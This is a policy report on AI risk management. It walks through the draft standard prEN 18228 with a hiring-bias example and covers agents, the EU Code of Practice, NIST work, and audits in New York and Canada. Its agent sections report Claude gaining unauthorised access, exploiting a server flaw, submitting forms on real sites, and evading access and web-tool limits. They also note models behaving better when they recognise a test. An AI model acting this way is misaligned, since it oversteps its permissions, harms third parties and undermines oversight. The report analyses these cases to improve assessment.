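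Annex B explains how a hazard leads to harm. This is how the chain might look in the hiring case:

| Link | Meaning | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A scoring rule marks down career breaks |
| Risk scenario | Presumably the events that lead from the hazard to people's exposure | A mother returning to work applies to an employer that interviews only the top-ranked applicants |
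| Hazardous situation | People are exposed to the hazard | The tool scores her application with the faulty rule |
| Harm | Injury to health, or interference with a fundamental right | She loses an interview because of a rule that mainly disadvantages women |

Separating the links helps because the vendor can intervene at more than one of them. It can remove the rule, or keep it and make sure a recruiter reads applications from people with career breaks.

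The draft departs most from ordinary product safety in its definition of harm. JTC 21 added interference with fundamental rights to Guide 51's definition, so missing out on a job interview can count as a harm. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can affect people's health or rights.

An interference can occur without causing any loss, as in the draft's example of someone reading another person's private information without consent. It can also occur without the affected people knowing about it, so rejected applicants count even if they never learn that software ranked them.

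Many applicants would probably also belong to a vulnerable group. Under the draft, these groups include people whose livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions, and vulnerability can be temporary, for example after a job loss.

The provider then estimates each risk from the probability and severity of the harm. Of the 400 women who would get an interview at equal rates, 60 don't get one, so the vendor could put the probability at 15%. Severity can be described in words, so the vendor might call it "serious", particularly for people who have been out of work for a long time.

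In the evaluation, the vendor compares the result with its criteria. The women's rate is 0.77 times the men's, below the limit of 0.90, so the vendor has to reduce the risk.

### Choosing a control

The draft's hierarchy of risk control follows the order in Article 9, which is close to Guide 51's: a safer design, then other measures to mitigate and control the remaining risk, then information for deployers and, where appropriate, training. The hiring vendor should therefore correct the scoring rule before it considers having recruiters reread a sample of low-ranked applications. Rereading a sample would find only a few of the people wrongly rejected.

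Suppose the vendor corrects the rule and the employer again receives 10,000 applications:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed, of 6,000 | 660 (11%) | 612 (10.2%) |
| Women interviewed, of 4,000 | 340 (8.5%) | 388 (9.7%) |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Women's shortfall | 60 | 12 |

This is a large improvement, and with a limit of 0.90 the vendor can record the residual risk as acceptable. A more cautious competitor with an identical tool and a limit of 0.96 would need at least 391 interviews for women. It would fall three short and have to do more work. Both companies have set an objective limit, as the draft requires, but the draft doesn't specify which limit is right.

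Meeting the limit may not end the vendor's duties, because Article 9 also requires design changes as far as technically feasible. A vendor that can easily remove the remaining shortfall should do so even if 0.95 satisfies its own criterion.

The limit should also come with conditions of use, because the ratio depends on the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve, the corrected tool's ratio would be only about 0.93 at an employer that interviews one applicant in a hundred. With a limit of 0.94, a vendor could truthfully report that the tool passes for the first employer but would have to report that it fails for this one.

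### Testing against the limit

Clause 8 covers the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting the tests. The JRC had wanted providers to show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their measures work.

One year of data from one employer is too little to assess the hiring tool. By chance alone, a perfectly fair tool would miss the 0.96 limit in roughly one year out of four, and a tool with a true ratio of 0.88 would pass the 0.90 limit more than a third of the time.

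The vendor could combine results from several customers. With ten employers of this size, a fair tool would miss the 0.96 limit only about 2% of the time. The vendor should therefore set both the limit and the amount of data before testing. Otherwise, it could keep testing until one year's results met the limit.

The draft notes that real-world testing can require the informed consent of participants, and it defines consent as voluntary. Applicants who think they won't be hired if they refuse aren't really free to refuse. The vendor could reduce this pressure by running the tool in the background while recruiters make their decisions without seeing the ranking.

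### Overall risk and monitoring

After controlling each risk, the provider evaluates the overall residual risk, because several small risks can add up for the same person. The corrected tool leaves women with a 3% chance of losing an interview they would otherwise have had. Suppose it has two other flaws of the same size, one affecting older applicants and one affecting people with foreign degrees. If the flaws are independent, an older woman with a foreign degree has about a 9% chance of losing an interview, which a vendor would miss if it looked at each flaw separately.

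The provider reviews the whole process, then continues to collect, review and act on information once the system is in use. The hiring vendor can see its own scores, but it needs the employers' figures to know who got an interview. The vendor would be wise to have employers promise those figures in the sales contract.

The vendor might also have to report some findings to the authorities. The draft repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes infringements of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. If monitoring showed that the tool had led an employer to discriminate unlawfully, the vendor might have to report the incident as well as correct the tool.

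### Can probability and severity measure a violation of rights?

Product safety engineers can estimate how often a plug overheats and how badly it burns people. Lawyers, by contrast, usually ask whether someone has interfered with a right and, if so, whether the interference was justified.

Under EU law on sex discrimination at work, a neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. This test has no fixed percentage. If the remaining 12 lost interviews come from a rule that nobody can justify, the employer may be breaking the law even though the tool's ratio of 0.95 meets the vendor's limit of 0.90. A tool with a ratio of 0.77 would fail that limit, but it may be lawful if women get fewer interviews because fewer of them have a licence that the job really requires.

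The European Commission uses a similar legal test for its own proposals. Its *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025) tells officials to gather data on whether a limit on rights is necessary and proportionate, and to look for less intrusive alternatives. A vendor that only multiplies or compares scores does not have to consider whether it could do without the rule.

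It is also unclear whether to count lowered scores or lost interviews. Suppose 600 of the 4,000 women have a career break and the faulty rule lowers all their scores. Most of them would not have reached the top 1,000 anyway, so only 60 lose an interview. If the harm is the lost interview, its estimated probability is 1.5%. But under the draft's definition an interference needs no material loss, so the vendor should arguably count all 600 women, which makes the estimate ten times higher, at 15%.

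Absolute rights are even harder to handle. The draft defines them as rights that nobody may limit or infringe under any circumstances. The usual example is the ban on torture, and it seems wrong for a company to set an acceptable probability of torture.

This objection is strong but less decisive than it looks, because courts use probability too, even for absolute rights. European states may not deport someone who would face a real risk of torture, and judges applying that rule must assess how likely the torture is. An AI system that helps officials with such cases will sometimes be wrong, and its provider needs to know how often.

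*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* argues that assessors can measure effects on rights directly with an appropriate approach to legal risk. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers and deployers of AI in areas such as employment and policing. According to ETUC, the agency's report shows that an approach based on fundamental rights is feasible. The report is evidence that companies can study these risks in an organised way, but it doesn't show that one scale can compare a privacy violation with a lost job.

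### What Annex C seems to offer

JTC 21 answers this mainly in Annex C, on fundamental rights. *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the contents page from Germany's national standards body, DIN, lists the annex's headings. They cover, in order, who is legally obliged to respect a right, the scope and nature of the protection, and the criteria for acceptable interferences, including how to assess the extent of an interference.

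The draft's definitions distinguish absolute rights from "qualified rights", such as privacy, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. A provider would presumably classify the right first, rule out any interference with an absolute right, and consider the legal conditions before accepting interference with a qualified one. This is much better than scoring every right from 1 to 5.

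A third category, "privately enforceable rights", is more worrying. It covers rights that private people and organisations have an enhanced legal duty to protect, whereas some other rights bind only states. The category makes little difference to the hiring vendor, because discrimination law clearly binds private employers. But Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights in general. A company could misuse the distinction to give less weight to rights that only a state must respect, even when it sells its product to a state.

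Annex C is also informative, so it contains no requirements of its own, and it is only about five pages long. A small vendor without a lawyer may find it hard to apply. Outside assessors could struggle too, because people who inspect lifts or toys have rarely had to decide whether an interference with privacy is proportionate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the JRC's finding that fundamental rights are new to this type of product standard and a new challenge for the bodies that check conformity.

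Numerical limits would still be useful as warnings. A ratio of 0.77 is a reason for the vendor to look for the cause, and the legal test then determines whether the rule behind it can stay. Meeting the 0.90 limit does not by itself permit the vendor to keep a rule, because the rule may still fail the legal test.

### Who should say what is acceptable?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights only if they are provided for by law, necessary and proportionate. Critics can fairly ask why a private committee should have any say in such limits, since JTC 21's members have no democratic mandate and many of them work for companies that will use the standard. The committee's minutes aren't public, so outsiders can't easily find out why it narrowed the standard's scope.

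JTC 21 avoided part of this problem by not setting any acceptable levels. But that leaves the decision to the provider, which has an even more direct interest in a lenient limit. Consumer groups and trade unions can at least argue with providers' engineers inside JTC 21, but they don't take part when a provider chooses between a limit of 0.90 and one of 0.96.

The presumption of conformity makes this more serious, because a regulator who thinks 0.90 is too low would have to rebut that presumption. prEN 18228 improves on ISO/IEC 42001 by making the provider focus on harm to people, but the provider still chooses the limit. Commission officials, whose checklist warns against wording that leaves room for arbitrary choices, will have to decide whether "objective criteria" is precise enough.

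A good defence of the draft is that it makes the vendor set a limit in advance and keep a record that a regulator can demand to see. Somebody has to decide how much difference is acceptable, because no hiring tool will produce exactly equal rates every year. A vendor without a written limit still makes this decision when it puts the product on sale, but nobody can examine its reasons. The JRC accepted that standards needn't prescribe specific measures for every system, but it wanted clear requirements on processes and outcomes, and "key criteria and priorities" for providers.

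Discrimination can be illegal even if its risk was judged acceptable under the standard. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, so a rejected job applicant can still sue the employer under equality law. The vendor's risk management file might even help her case if she can obtain it.

The defence justifies letting vendors decide on the record, but applicants and employers can't see that record unless the vendor shares it. The vendor could state its limit in the instructions for use, which the Act already requires to describe the system's performance for particular groups when appropriate. An employer could then compare the 0.90 tool with the 0.96 one before buying.

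### The enquiry and the road to publication

The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026) records a 12-week ballot starting on 7 May, which would have ended on 30 July. No result was public by December 2026.

A negative vote wouldn't necessarily prevent the standard from being published. The sister standard on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026. It fell short on the number of countries in favour and on the population-weighted vote, and it attracted 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. The drafters revised it, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed it as published in July.

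Critics of the draft could get fewer changes to the first edition if the vote is positive. If the organisations then skip the final vote, the comments will go into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 will start preparing after publication, as CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained. A trade union that wants the first edition to require consultation with workers may do better if the draft fails. National bodies that want major changes therefore have a reason to vote against a text they mostly support.

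None of the comments on the May draft seem to be public. In June 2025, trade unions prepared joint comments on two drafts from the same working group, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, but that article doesn't reproduce them. Equinet, the network of equality bodies, had contributed papers on human oversight and risk management by September 2024.

Germany consulted the public twice on prEN 18228. DIN published an English-only version on 15 May 2026, then withdrew it and issued a version in German and English. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a comment period of 11 September to 11 November for the second version. DIN gives no reason for the change, but the most likely one is the translation. Both versions contain the same European draft, and DIN had done much the same with prEN 18286. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a comment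 deadline of 20 April for the bilingual version of that standard, well after the European enquiry had closed. The second consultation is therefore not a sign that JTC 21 rewrote prEN 18228 or that the vote failed. It also came too late to influence a German vote cast by the end of July, although the comments could still affect a later revision.

The drafters will probably have to update at least the draft's only normative reference, meaning a document whose content forms part of the requirements. That document is a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, subjects that JTC 21 had split into three separate parts by July, according to Portail Qualité. The draft standard on bias, which would matter most to the hiring vendor, is not a normative reference. JTC 21 is also planning a technical report on impact assessment and fundamental rights. It could expand on Annex C, but technical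 reports can't add requirements.

iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. The duties for hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027, so even if JTC 21 keeps to its schedule, vendors will have about eight months to apply the finished standard, and the Commission will need part of that time to decide whether to cite it.

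## Assessing general-purpose models and agents, 2023 to 2026

Under prEN 18228, as under most older methods, a provider starts from its system's intended purpose. This works well for a tool that ranks job applicants, but much less well for a general-purpose AI model, because such a model can do many tasks and other companies can build it into many systems. The same model may summarise job applications in one product and write software in another.

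Agents are even harder to assess because they take actions as well as give answers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines an agent as a system that can interact with its environment, receive information and act by itself to pursue a goal. An agent usually combines a generative model with software that lets the model use tools, such as a web browser or an email account.

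Suppose the employer drops its ranking tool and gives recruiters a general assistant. At first they use it to summarise applications. A month later some of them ask it whom to interview, and one connects it to the office email so it can send the invitations. The employer now has an automated hiring system that nobody decided to introduce and nobody has assessed.

### Which steps fail

The vendor of a ranking tool can list its intended use and a few likely misuses, but a general assistant has so many uses that its vendor could list a thousand and still miss an important one. With an agent, the order of actions also matters. If an agent can choose among 20 actions at each step, a ten-step task can unfold in 20¹⁰ ways, or about ten trillion. Most of these sequences are pointless or harmless, but no assessor can check them all.

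Estimating probability is also difficult. The hiring vendor could count lost interviews, but how often a general model causes harm depends on what millions of people ask it to do, and some harmful actions are so rare that ordinary testing would miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its model, Claude, might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If each incident was a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. At that rate, a tester would have had about a 2% chance of seeing an incident in 1,000 runs, and would have needed about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance. The rate would probably be quite different for other tasks, so the tester couldn't reuse it.

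Testing in the real setting fails because a general-purpose model has no single setting. Testers can also mistake a live environment for a simulated one. Anthropic later found a fourth incident of this kind. In all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Conversely, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use.

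Some of the work is still possible if the assessor changes what to look at:

| Usual step | What an assessor can do instead |
|---|---|
| List the uses | List the tools, data and accounts the agent can reach |
| Estimate the probability of harm | Test whether the model is capable of causing the harm at all |
| Test in the real setting | Have each deployer test its own use |
| Change the design | Restrict what the agent may do |
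| Monitor the harm | Also log actions and look for departures from instructions |

Some capability tests measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it, but small studies can't measure it reliably. Suppose 50 novices try a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help and 50 try it with only a search engine, and 12 succeed in the first group and 6 in the second. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but chance would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time even if the model made no difference. The testers would need some 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Methods for such studies are still unsettled. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked on 24 November for comments on a draft.

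### The maker, the provider and the deployer

Assessing a hiring product built on a general-purpose model usually falls to the company that makes the model, the vendor that builds the product, and the employer that uses it. Each knows things the others don't. The model's maker knows the training data, the vendor knows the instructions and tools it added, and only the employer knows who applied and who got an interview.

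The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give vendors enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Future of Life Institute's guide to the EU code for these models, lists a matching commitment. Makers that sign the code also agree to give the EU's AI Office information on request, including when a national authority is checking a high-risk system built on their model. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from this commitment if they meet certain conditions, unless their models are among the most advanced.

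Employers aren't on that list of recipients, so they depend on what the vendor passes on. If the maker tells the vendor that the model reads Polish less reliably than English, and the vendor leaves this out of its instructions, an employer with Polish applicants won't know to test for the difference.

Duties can also pass from one company to another without anyone noticing, because whether a system is high-risk depends on how it is used. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The employer whose recruiters started asking the assistant whom to interview may have become a provider, which would require it to run a risk management process and write technical documentation. The original provider normally has to help, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand, which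 it could do with a sentence in its terms of service. The employer could then have a provider's duties and very little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a more practical division of tasks in their risk management profile for general-purpose AI, which they first published in November 2023 and have since revised. The profile follows NIST's four functions and adds advice for the makers of large models, marking some items as priorities. It advises each organisation to take on the tasks it has the information and ability to do, especially where it has much more of both than others in the chain. By that rule, the maker would test for dangerous capabilities and the employer would compare interview rates. The profile is voluntary, and since it comes from a university instead of a standards body, no committee of interested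 parties has voted on it.

An employer can learn a lot without access to the model. It can count interviews, as before, and submit each of 1,000 past applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose 60 applications pass the cut-off only with the man's name and 30 only with the woman's. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand such tests. The employer can test the effect of career breaks the same way, and submit identical applications repeatedly to see whether the answers vary.

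A buyer can't inspect the training data or see how the model behaves without its safety filters, and may not know that the maker has updated the model. Buyers should therefore ask for notice of updates and repeat the paired test after each one.

Even if every employer did this, they would miss some effects. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of an interview at each of ten employers. If the employers judge independently, there is a 35% chance that none of them will interview the applicant. If they all use the same model and it ranks the applicant the same way each time, the chance of getting no interviews is 90%. Each employer's own figures would look the same in both cases, so only the model's maker, or a regulator with data from many employers, could detect the difference.

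### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed separate duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In place of standards, the Commission relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code over nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all makers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for makers of the most advanced ones, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

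A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risks. Before it puts a model on the EU market, it goes through four steps, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full:

1. It identifies the risks and writes scenarios of how each could come about. Four risks are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
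2. It analyses each risk. Staff gather outside information, for instance from past incidents, test the model, work out how harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. To do this it defines tiers, mainly by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.
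4. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It may proceed only once it has judged all the risks acceptable.

The company then sends the AI Office a report with its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. After release, it has to keep monitoring the model and give independent evaluators free access, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a limit of five days for a serious cyberattack.

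The tiers let a company assess a model without knowing how it will be used. A tier might be "can break into a well-protected network without human help", which testers can check regardless of who the customers are. The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, as under prEN 18228, but it has to justify that decision to the AI Office before release, which gives officials an earlier chance to object.

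The method is much weaker at detecting ordinary harms. A shortfall of 60 interviews at one employer is not a systemic risk, so the maker could follow the whole chapter without looking for it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expects the chapter to improve safety meaningfully if enough companies adopt the Code.

### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

The AI Act lets makers use a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only cited standards give a presumption of conformity. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office can therefore find that a company broke the law even if it accepts that the company followed every step of the Code.

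This difference makes sense because national standards bodies vote on harmonised standards but never voted on the Code, although the experts consulted widely on it.

The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated that month. No request had become public by early December. Without a request, the Commission can't write common specifications for these models either.

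### Work on agents at NIST and in the standards committees

NIST's AI centre launched a programme on agents in February 2026. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to help industry write standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a concept paper about identity by 2 April.

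Responsibility for an agent's actions depends on identifying the agent. If an agent sends a rejection email, someone has to be able to establish whose agent it was and whether it had permission. The work is at an early stage. In late October, Booth (2026) was still discussing design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI, with a new index for agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

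This programme is mainly about security and getting different companies' agents to work together. It could help the employer stop an outsider from hijacking its hiring agent, but it offers much less help in checking whether the agent treats women fairly.

The *Key Practices* of October 2026 are more immediately useful. They are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though deployers may use them too. The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For example, an organisation should give an agent only the access it needs, tell it clearly what is out of bounds, and assume that it will often find and exploit weaknesses.

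The agencies also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. Guide 51, by contrast, defines risk in terms of harm. An assessor can recognise a control incident without knowing the agent's purpose or whether anyone was harmed, which avoids much of the difficulty of assessing agents that have no defined purpose. Assessors must still judge which actions are "significant", and the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work.

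Neither SC 42 nor JTC 21 appears to have published a method for assessing agents yet. SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has defined an AI agent since 2022 as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. That definition covers both a robot vacuum cleaner and a system that runs a company's recruitment. SC 42's current amendment on generative AI also concerns terminology. According to the European Commission, the ten topics on which JTC 21 was asked to develop standards all concern high-risk systems, so the resulting standards will cover an agent only if it has a high-risk use.

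### A test case: Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and left out many details to protect the organisations concerned, so the matches in this table are only plausible guesses:

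| What Claude did | What might have caught it |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | A strict list of sites the agent may contact |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | A list of what the agent's tools can do, followed by a block on sending forms |
| Got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | Clear instructions about access, and monitoring for breaches |
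| Used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web tool | Attempts by testers to defeat the limits before use |

A statement of purpose would probably have revealed none of these, because Claude could use illegitimate means to do an entirely legitimate task. Estimating probability and severity might even have been falsely reassuring, since an assessor who correctly predicted minimal impact could have accepted the risk.

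Hazard identification is the best candidate, if the assessor starts from the agent's tools. An assessor who lists live web access should soon ask what happens if the agent submits a form. The next step is to restrict the agent, and the order of remedies used in product safety applies well here. A written warning in the agent's instructions is the weakest measure, because the agent may not follow it. Anthropic chose a design change, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A company that sells a browsing agent can't do the same, because its customers are paying for live web access. It would have to block particular actions or ask a person to approve them.

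An impact assessment could also have helped, but only if the assessor had considered the people who run the websites. They are neither users nor customers, and they never agreed to take part in a test. ISO and IEC's definition of interested parties is broad enough to include them. The *Key Practices* suggest setting up a channel where outsiders like them can report what an agent has done.

Monitoring would have caught the actions late at best, and it can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for the earlier cybersecurity incidents overlooked a set of transcripts. The company found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Few deployers could afford a search that large, which is a good reason to put more effort into limiting access beforehand.

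### Set a minimum now, or wait?

People who want standards soon can point out that companies already use agents and that incidents have already happened. A voluntary code does little about a company that doesn't sign it. Much of the advice isn't new, since security engineers have restricted access and kept logs for decades. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter think it could be a starting point for global standards.

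The argument for waiting to set a standard is that measurement methods are unsettled. NIST is still collecting comments on how to measure uplift and on what to call attacks on agents. If a committee fixed a test now, companies could train their models to pass it, and the standard might stay in force for years after the test had stopped being informative.

The AI Act's compute threshold illustrates the risk of fixing numbers early. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The same experts wrote their chapter with about 5 to 15 companies in mind, but they warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, much more often than ISO and IEC have to review their standards, with emergency updates in rare cases.

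This argument is strong against standardising capability tests and thresholds, but weak against standardising access limits, logs, incident reports or the information that makers give to vendors. For example, an employer should be told about a model update even if the science of measurement is immature. The Commission could request standards for those items now and leave the tiers in the Code. Companies would then get a presumption of conformity for their documentation and reporting, but would still have to convince the AI Office that their models are safe enough to release.

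## What is known about whether assessments work

An assessment can fail in several ways. The organisation may never carry it out, or two assessors may reach opposite conclusions about the same system. The assessor may miss the real problem, or the organisation may deploy the system unchanged after the assessor finds it. There is fairly good evidence, mostly from New York City and Canada, on whether organisations do AI assessments at all. Researchers know much more about whether assessments change anything in factories than about whether they do so for AI.

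### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the closest thing to a large test of whether assessments work. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex and race every year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. (In the hiring example, the women's impact ratio is 0.77.) The employer must post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't require the employer to act on a low ratio, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out.

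In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for these documents at 391 employers for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Most of the employers had hired graduates of Cornell University, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
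|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than one in twenty of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools. Others may use them and consider themselves exempt, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets any of these criteria. For example, the law applies to an employer that chooses 1,000 applicants to interview by their ranking alone. Another employer can use the same tool, interview the same people, and claim an exemption by describing the ranking as one factor among many.

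Outsiders can count only the employers that comply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio of 0.77 could help a plaintiff in a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the fine. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

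In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department identified one problem in the audits that 32 companies had posted, while the state auditors identified at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

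The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's warning to clients, names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's early priorities. It is unknown whether more employers now post audits.

The city's own use of AI has a similar weakness. A state audit found that the city's risk assessments of its AI systems were voluntary and that agencies themselves reported which tools they used (City & State, August 2026).

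A duty to disclose works badly when the organisation decides in private whether it has the duty. Complaints can't make up for this, since rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them. The city could instead require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement on whether it uses a screening tool and the grounds for any exemption it claims. An employer that filed nothing would then clearly be breaking the law.

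### Counting Canada's assessments

Canada's federal departments must publish the results of their scored questionnaires, so the assessments are easier to find. An early Research Money article, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cited a newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. The immigration department had published seven by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary question (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, *CIMM*, 2023). The government as a whole had published 22 by August 2024 (Kaye, *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, 2024), or about four a year since the directive took effect.

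In November 2025 the government released a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 departments and agencies. The difference between 22 and 409 doesn't show that departments ignore the rules. The directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions about people or businesses, and 86% of the registered systems were for internal use, such as an assistant that answers officials' questions about travel expenses. Some were only pilots, and the two figures also have different dates.

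The other 14%, about 57 systems, also can't be taken as the number that needed an assessment, because a tool that only officials use can still help them decide who gets a visa. None of the fields that Das and colleagues describe records whether the directive applies to a system. Adding that field, with a link to the assessment, would let anyone easily calculate the compliance rate.

The register also lacks information that an assessor would need. Das and colleagues found that it describes the technology but mostly leaves out how much discretion officials keep, how they are trained and how they deal with uncertain results.

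### What the published audits miss

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every New York bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below the 0.8 rule of thumb.

This seems to contradict Wright and colleagues, who found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. Most of the difference is probably in what they counted. Their 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are distributed at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. A company's claim that nearly all its ratios are fine and a critic's claim that half of all audits contain a warning sign could therefore both be true.

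Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave applicants with missing data out of the calculation.

Missing data on applicants' sex could substantially change the result for the corrected hiring tool. The tool selected 388 of 4,000 women and 612 of 6,000 men for interviews, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.95. Suppose another 1,000 applicants didn't state their sex. In the extreme case where all of them were women and none got an interview, the women's rate would be 388 out of 5,000, and the ratio would be 0.76. If only 400 of them were women, the same share as among the other applicants, and the men's rate didn't change, the ratio could fall no lower than about 0.86.

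Gerchick and colleagues made both kinds of calculation for the real audits. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28% under the milder one. The missing data therefore often makes a good published ratio weak evidence that a tool doesn't discriminate, though it doesn't show that the tools do discriminate.

Some audits had almost no connection with real hiring. The law allows test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which tends to give every group similar results whatever the tool does. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

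An audit that looks at only one stage of a process can miss bias, even if its figures are accurate. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined both shortlisting and hiring at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women were 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, so their chance of being hired was about 0.93 times men's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But their chance of being shortlisted was 0.79 times men's for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 times for full-time jobs, and salary gaps persisted in 15 of 20 sectors.

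All of this concerns one kind of harm that is unusually easy to count. No study appears to have compared a large set of AI impact assessments with the harms to privacy, autonomy or democracy that later occurred. Such a study would be hard to do, partly because organisations rarely publish their data protection assessments.

### Would another assessor agree?

The state and city reviewers in New York read the same documents and reached very different results. The comparison is imperfect because the state auditors were looking for the city's mistakes, and their 17 items were potential problems, several of which could have involved the same company. Still, the city's reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and this lack of procedure probably explains at least part of the gap.

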